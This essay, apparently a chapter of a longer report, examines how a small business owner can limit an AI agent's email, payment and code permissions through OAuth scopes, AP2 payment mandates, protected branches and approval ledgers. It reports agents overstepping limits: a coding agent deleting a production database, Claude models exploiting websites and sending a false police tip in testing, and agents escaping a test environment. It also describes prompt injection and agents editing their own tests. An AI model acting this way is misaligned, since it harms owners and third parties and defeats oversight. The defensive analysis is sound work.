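Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they would need to oversee it. An owner who has not looked at an invoice for a year may no longer notice a strange one. Tomašev and colleagues worry about people who end up with nominal authority but no moral connection to the outcome.

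The two sides are largely describing different arrangements. A program's approval seems to count as the owner's control if four things are true:

- She wrote the rule it applies, or read it and accepted it.
- The checker can see the facts that the rule refers to.
- When her permission is missing, the action stops or the question reaches her, even if the likely harm is small.
- Somebody regularly reads a sample of the approvals, and a change to the rule changes later decisions.

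If she has stated no limits, the objection holds however often the guesses turn out well. Other people may still have control, though. People at Anthropic wrote the more than twenty default block rules that come with auto mode, and a checker that applies them responds to those people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count that as human control if tracing also holds. But most of the control would then belong to Anthropic, and the user might not know it. Anthropic also leaves much of the responsibility with her by telling users in its documentation not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

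Users can take some of that control back. Anthropic's settings accept rules written in ordinary prose. Some rules block an action even if the user asks for it, while others can be overridden by an exception or a specific request. A general request is not enough, so "clean up the repo" leaves the block on overwriting shared history in place. These rules could express the authorization boundaries from the owner's normative agenda. She could also state a limit in conversation, and the checker would apply it, but the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

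The condition about facts is harder to meet than it sounds. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, note that the same command for clearing out old build files may delete only those files in one project but source code in another. Their checker therefore runs each command in an isolated copy first and judges the resulting changes. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this checker, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. A bank transfer cannot be tried out first, but the payment tool can give the checker the balance that the transfer would leave and the date when wages are next due.

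With those two figures and the owner's written rule, a checker could protect the wages every Thursday without interrupting her. It could do much less with her two payments to new accounts, because those depend on what the supplier says on the phone, and the checker has nothing to read until she calls.

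## Permissions over accounts, payments and code

The joinery owner has to express her limits as settings in other companies' software. Her agent uses her email account, pays from the firm's bank account and edits a script. Email providers, payment companies and code hosts each offer different ways to state what an agent may do, and some of her reasons can't be expressed in any of them.

### What an access token allows

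People seldom need to give an app their password any more. Under OAuth 2.0, the dominant standard, the user approves the app's access and the app receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with every request. The token has scopes, which name kinds of access, such as reading or sending mail. The email provider refuses any request outside those scopes, and the user can cancel the token without changing her password.

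*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) lists 15 permissions that a software company might give its agents, each matching a credential or limit that software can enforce. One of these, permission to send email outside the company, covers both asking about an order number and sending the payroll file to a stranger.

The owner could narrow this permission by allowing only known suppliers as recipients, banning attachments and setting a limit of 20 messages a day. Ordinary code could enforce all three rules. But suppose cash is short and the agent writes to a sole trader on the list, "We will pay you on Friday." The message has no attachment and is only the fourth that day, so it is sent. The trader relies on the promise and buys materials, and the money doesn't come. The message was wrong because the firm could not afford to keep the promise, which the email provider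 has no way to know. Many of the owner's reasons concern what a particular message will lead someone to do, but a scope describes only a kind of action.

Noyan objects that companies usually give an agent every permission its role might ever need, and proposes three layers of control: a fixed ceiling for each department, a classifier that predicts what the current task requires, and rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. An engineering agent asked to summarise a page from the company's knowledge base would be allowed to read the knowledge base, but not to use the twelve other tools its department allows. Someone could fool the classifier by tampering with the task description, but the agent would still get no permissions above the ceiling and no forbidden combinations.

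The combination rules matter most to the joinery. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Anyone who hides an instruction in the incoming text may be able to make such an agent send them the private data. The invoice agent meets all three conditions because it can see the firm's finances, receives email from strangers and writes to suppliers. In Noyan's invented company, a rule removes external email from any agent that can read the database. The owner could do much the same by having her agent only draft emails, which she would send herself. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, so this change would also make mistakes easier to undo.

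So far Noyan has published 600 invented tasks for training and testing the classifier, but no test of whether the three layers stop attacks. In the first version, 46 tasks needed a permission that the department's ceiling ruled out, and that number fell to three after revisions to the company's policy. Even a carefully written policy will probably forbid some ordinary work until someone tries it out.

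### An identity of the agent's own

Outside services cannot distinguish an agent from its owner if it logs in with her password or reuses her token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and says it is common, especially among agents that work through a web browser. If the agent accepts a fraudster's bank details while signed in as the owner, the bank's log records the acceptance as hers. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads either to impersonation or to permanent keys with far too much access, and that both destroy the accountability that made OAuth useful.

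The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. Anyone who reads the log can then tell the owner's actions from the agent's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building this on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that already issues an "ID token" with information about the human user. It also describes a server where the user can set one policy for all her agents. If the joinery added a second agent for fuel bills, the owner would not have to enter her limits again.

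Agents that pass work to other agents need rules for the whole chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires that no agent pass on more permissions than it has and that whoever delegates explicitly consents. It also recommends a time limit for each delegation and calls for a reliable way to cancel it. Under these rules, the invoice agent could ask a helper to check a supplier's address without giving it the power to pay. However, *AI Identity* reports that no standard format exists yet for recording such a chain, which makes it hard for one company's software to check a delegation that began in another's.

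An agent can also request a permission only when it needs one. *AI Identity* describes a procedure in which the agent sends its request to the identity provider, the service that confirms the user's identity. The provider sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues the access token only if she agrees. A hijacked agent cannot fake her answer because it never handles the prompt. But if the prompt reads only "Allow payments?", she has to accept or refuse without knowing which payments she would be allowing.

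Some systems deliberately run agents under the user's identity. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs with the scientist's own identity and token, so that the facility can attribute every job to a person and limit the agent to that person's privileges. However, the facility cannot tell from the identity alone whether the scientist or the agent submitted a job, which matters when the scientist has to explain what happened.

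A token that names both parties links an action back to the person who authorised it, as tracing requires, but it cannot show that she understood what she was authorising.

### How a signed payment mandate works

Payment permissions can be much more exact. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added payments made while the user is away. The same month, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords with passkeys. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that one of the alliance's working groups will develop AP2 further.

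The user gives permission through a mandate, a digitally signed record of what she has authorised. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Descriptions of earlier versions, such as PayPal's, use the terms "cart" and "intent" mandates instead.

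When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. A "trusted surface", which is a screen with no language model behind it, shows them to the user. She confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
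3. The agent passes the payment mandate to the user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
4. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential covers the same checkout, and both return signed receipts.

The mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the checkout. If anyone changes the price or swaps an item, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails.

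When the user will be absent, there is no basket yet for her to sign. The agent tells her what it thinks it should buy, and she signs "open" mandates that contain constraints, such as a list of merchants and a maximum price. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent later finds something suitable, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check both signatures and test the purchase against every applicable constraint. They treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed, and the merchant can call the user back to approve the purchase herself.

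The merchant sees only the basket, while the payment companies see the payee, the amount and the card or account, but not the items. The hash links the two mandates, so an investigator can put them together in a dispute.

AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text takes over an agent. This is a sound starting point, but two parts of the design are weaker. First, AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to sign the mandates after getting the user's consent on its own screen, which leaves the merchant with only that company's word that the user agreed. Second, the agent's side is responsible for not using one open mandate for several purchases at once. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so preventing this misuse depends on keeping the agent's signing key in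 ordinary code, out of the language model's reach.

### A mandate for the invoice agent

AP2 began with card payments, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers among future plans. Suppose the joinery's bank supported it anyway. The owner's open payment mandate for January might look like this:

| Constraint | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | The invoice agent only |
| When | 1 to 31 January |
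| Payees | The 22 suppliers on her list |
| Source of the money | The firm's current account |
| Each payment | At most £5,000 |
| Total for the month | At most £15,000 |
| Number of payments | At most 60, at any time |

The trusted surface should show her these amounts in pounds. AP2 states the limit on each payment in the currency's smallest unit, so £5,000 becomes 500,000 pence, but its example of a total budget appears to use whole dollars. Confusing the two units would make a limit 100 times too high or too low.

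The £4,180 paid to the fraudster is below the limit for a single payment, so only the list of payees could have stopped it. AP2 describes a payee by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, but has no field for an account number. The list therefore protects her only if someone has linked the timber merchant's identifier to the right account, and a fraudster would try to get that record changed. The merchant would also have to sign each invoice as a checkout, which the fraudster could not do without the merchant's key. Many sole traders would not manage to sign invoices this way, though a large timber company might.

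This mandate would not have protected the wages either, because each of the four invoices that used up the wage money was within the limit. AP2 lets people define new constraints if they specify a data format and an evaluation rule, so the owner could require that the balance after a payment cover the next wage bill. That constraint is easy to write, and her bank knows the balance.

Her agenda also includes her wish to keep the timber merchant's goodwill, a reason that no constraint can state. A constraint permits or forbids a single payment, but this reason affects which permitted payment should come first, and how much it counts depends on who else is waiting. She could make it a rule that the timber merchant always comes first, but she doesn't believe the merchant always should.

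More generally, a mandate can stop a payment the agent should hold, but it cannot make the agent pay a bill that is due, so it enforces only half of tracking. If the agent never paid the timber merchant, it would violate no constraint.

### Mastercard's scheme

Card networks are developing similar controls. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree* (October 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets an assistant, for example, watch ticket prices and buy seats within a set budget. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Umoh that the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. AP2's mandates record much the same facts.

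Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent framework with Google and contributed it to the alliance alongside AP2. AP2 and Agent Pay seem to differ mainly in reach. AP2 should eventually work with any kind of payment and any merchant that adopts it, while Agent Pay comes from a single network with 3.7 billion accounts.

McLaughlin also told Umoh that people are a backstop, because they can refuse a purchase even when an agent has gone rogue. That works only if the person can tell in time that something is wrong. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse too, but they approved most of the dangerous commands.

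### Who bears the loss

European payment rules often require strong customer authentication, which usually means proving identity in two independent ways. For online payments, the customer's consent must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. A user who signs for a finished basket can meet this requirement fairly easily. It is less clear that the joinery owner would meet it by signing a mandate for 22 possible payees and any amount up to £5,000. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a March briefing from the law firm Osborne Clarke, listed authentication, authorisation and liability among the questions that agent payments raise in the EU, where existing schemes were still pilots.

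The legal protections for customers are also "murky", as Bramwell (2026) puts it in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the outcome may depend on which type of card the agent used. A New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

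That rule seems fair, but it leaves out the harder cases. If the invoice agent paid £6,000 against a limit of £5,000, the provider would be liable, and under AP2 the payment companies should also have blocked the payment. But in Umoh's example, an agent stays within its budget and books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date, a mistake that doesn't break any limit the user had signed.

In such a case, better evidence could make the user's position worse. AP2's documentation describes its records as helping payment networks decide who is accountable, and leaves that decision to the networks. The records for the flight would show a genuine signature, a valid mandate and a price within the limit. They would prove that the user authorised a purchase of this kind, and a bank could easily treat that as proof that she should bear the loss. Tracing would also require asking whether the provider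 had told her how often the agent gets dates wrong.

### Sandboxes, protected branches and separate keys

Mistakes in code are often cheap because an agent can work on a copy. Developers use three main kinds of limit:

- A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and may cut off its access to the internet.
- A protected branch is a version of the code that the hosting service will not change until certain conditions are met, such as a reviewer's approval.
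- Separate credentials keep the passwords for production, the live system that a business depends on, away from the agent.

These limits specify exactly where an agent may act, but they barely address what its code should do. The owner can put the reconciliation script on a protected branch, but no permission setting can require the script to report accurately. Tests can check part of that requirement. For example, a test could give the script a payment to an unknown account and fail unless the script flags it. The test needs the same protection as the script, or the agent can change the test.

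Most products combine several limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey published in May 2026, examined 21 deployed agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. Sixteen let users set the agent's scope, such as which folders it may open. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies. The survey found that none of the 21 used a model to check each action against the user's original request. That finding is now out of date, because Claude Code's auto mode does something very similar.

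The survey records which controls exist but not how well they work, and it identifies a weakness in each of the three common ones. Permission scopes tend to grow, because every click on "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them. People get tired of approval requests. Written policies are often just text that the agent reads, so compliance depends on a model that a hostile web page might have misled.

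The survey argues that human controls must be more reliable than automatic ones because so many companies chose them independently. That inference is weak, since companies could also have chosen approval buttons because they are easy to build and move some of the responsibility to the user.

### Approval at the moment of commitment

Suppose the agent proposes a change to the reconciliation script that corrects a date format, and the owner approves it at 10:00. At 10:20, the agent adds a line that puts an unknown account number in the timber merchant's entry. At 10:30, it merges the change. A poorly designed system would still log the change as approved, although the owner never saw the line with the account number.

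Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to prevent this. They store each approval in a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite, together with the evidence the reviewer saw. A small program called an adapter holds the only credential for the final action, such as merging code or publishing an article. Just before acting, it checks four things:

1. The work actually passed through the approval step that this kind of action requires.
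2. The approval belongs to the same version of the rules, and of the ledger, that the software fixed when the work began.
3. The thing about to take effect is exactly what the reviewer approved, or the version the reviewer edited.
4. If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaced a fresh review, the policy allowed that.

The owner's ten o'clock approval would fail the third check because the added line changes the hash. AP2 protects a basket similarly. GitHub's protected branches can also tie an approval to specific changes, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that they don't preserve the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the rules that applied. Command prompts like those in Claude Code and Cursor control an action before it runs but leave no record that a later check could use.

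Human control over these actions depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login used to carry it out. Now an agent can hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

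Their evidence shows the design is feasible. In a test on invented workflows, the software accepted the sound plans and rejected those with a planted fault, such as a missing approval step. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with an approval system in real use, and none of the data included proof of the reviewers' credentials.

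Even a perfect version would preserve bad approvals as well as good ones. The approval the owner clicked at the building site would pass all four checks if the payment sent matched the one on her screen. But the ledger would at least keep a record of what the screen showed, so an investigator could see that the old account number was missing.

### When the limits failed

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. The survey of 21 systems attributes this to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which let the agent write to live resources during a development task. The permission failed, since an agent without the live database's credentials could not have deleted anything. Tracking failed too, because users who ask for development work almost never want live data deleted. Whether tracing failed depends on who knew about the configuration. If the company knew that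 development work could reach live data and the user assumed it couldn't, then one party had the knowledge and another had the responsibility, as with the weapon's programmers and commanders.

In a 2026 case reported by Umoh, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had exploited vulnerabilities in websites and sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Presumably no tester had a reason to want that, so tracking failed. The permissions probably failed too, because the agents could reach real websites and a real police force. Tracing held up better in one respect, since Anthropic publicly identified its own models as the source. But it did so afterwards, which does not show that anyone understood beforehand what the models might do.

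In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated the incident that August as a case where agents exceeded their intended limits.

### Comparing the three domains

| | Accounts | Payments | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Rarely, once a message has gone | Sometimes, if the money is still there | Usually, if there is an earlier version or a backup |
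| How exact can limits be? | Exact about the kind of action, vague about content | Exact about payee, amount, date and total | Exact about files and systems, partial about what the code does |
| Who can undo it? | At best, the recipient | The payee, the bank or the card network | The firm itself |

Payments may be the easiest of an agent's powers to limit well, even though they look like the most dangerous. Most of what an owner fears about a payment depends on the payee's name, the account number and the amount, all of which she can limit exactly. She should put most of her effort into these limits, because once the money has gone she depends on other people to get it back.

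Mistakes in code are the easiest to undo, as long as the agent works on a copy. The owner can let it experiment there and save her attention for when a change goes live. Mistakes are harder to undo once the code affects something outside the firm's control. Restoring last week's script takes a minute, but it doesn't reverse a payment that the altered script failed to flag.

Email may deserve more caution than it usually gets, even though sending a message is free. The limits do little to control a message's content, and once it is sent, only the recipient can disregard it. When a message makes a promise or contains private information, holding it as a draft until the owner approves it is probably worth the delay.

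The three kinds of permission also affect one another. Many services send password resets by email, so an agent with permission to read the owner's email might be able to get into accounts she never gave it access to. If the reconciliation script contains the bank's credential, an agent with permission to edit the script can, in effect, make payments. She can reduce both risks by having resets sent to a mailbox the agent cannot read and keeping the bank's credential inside the payment tool.
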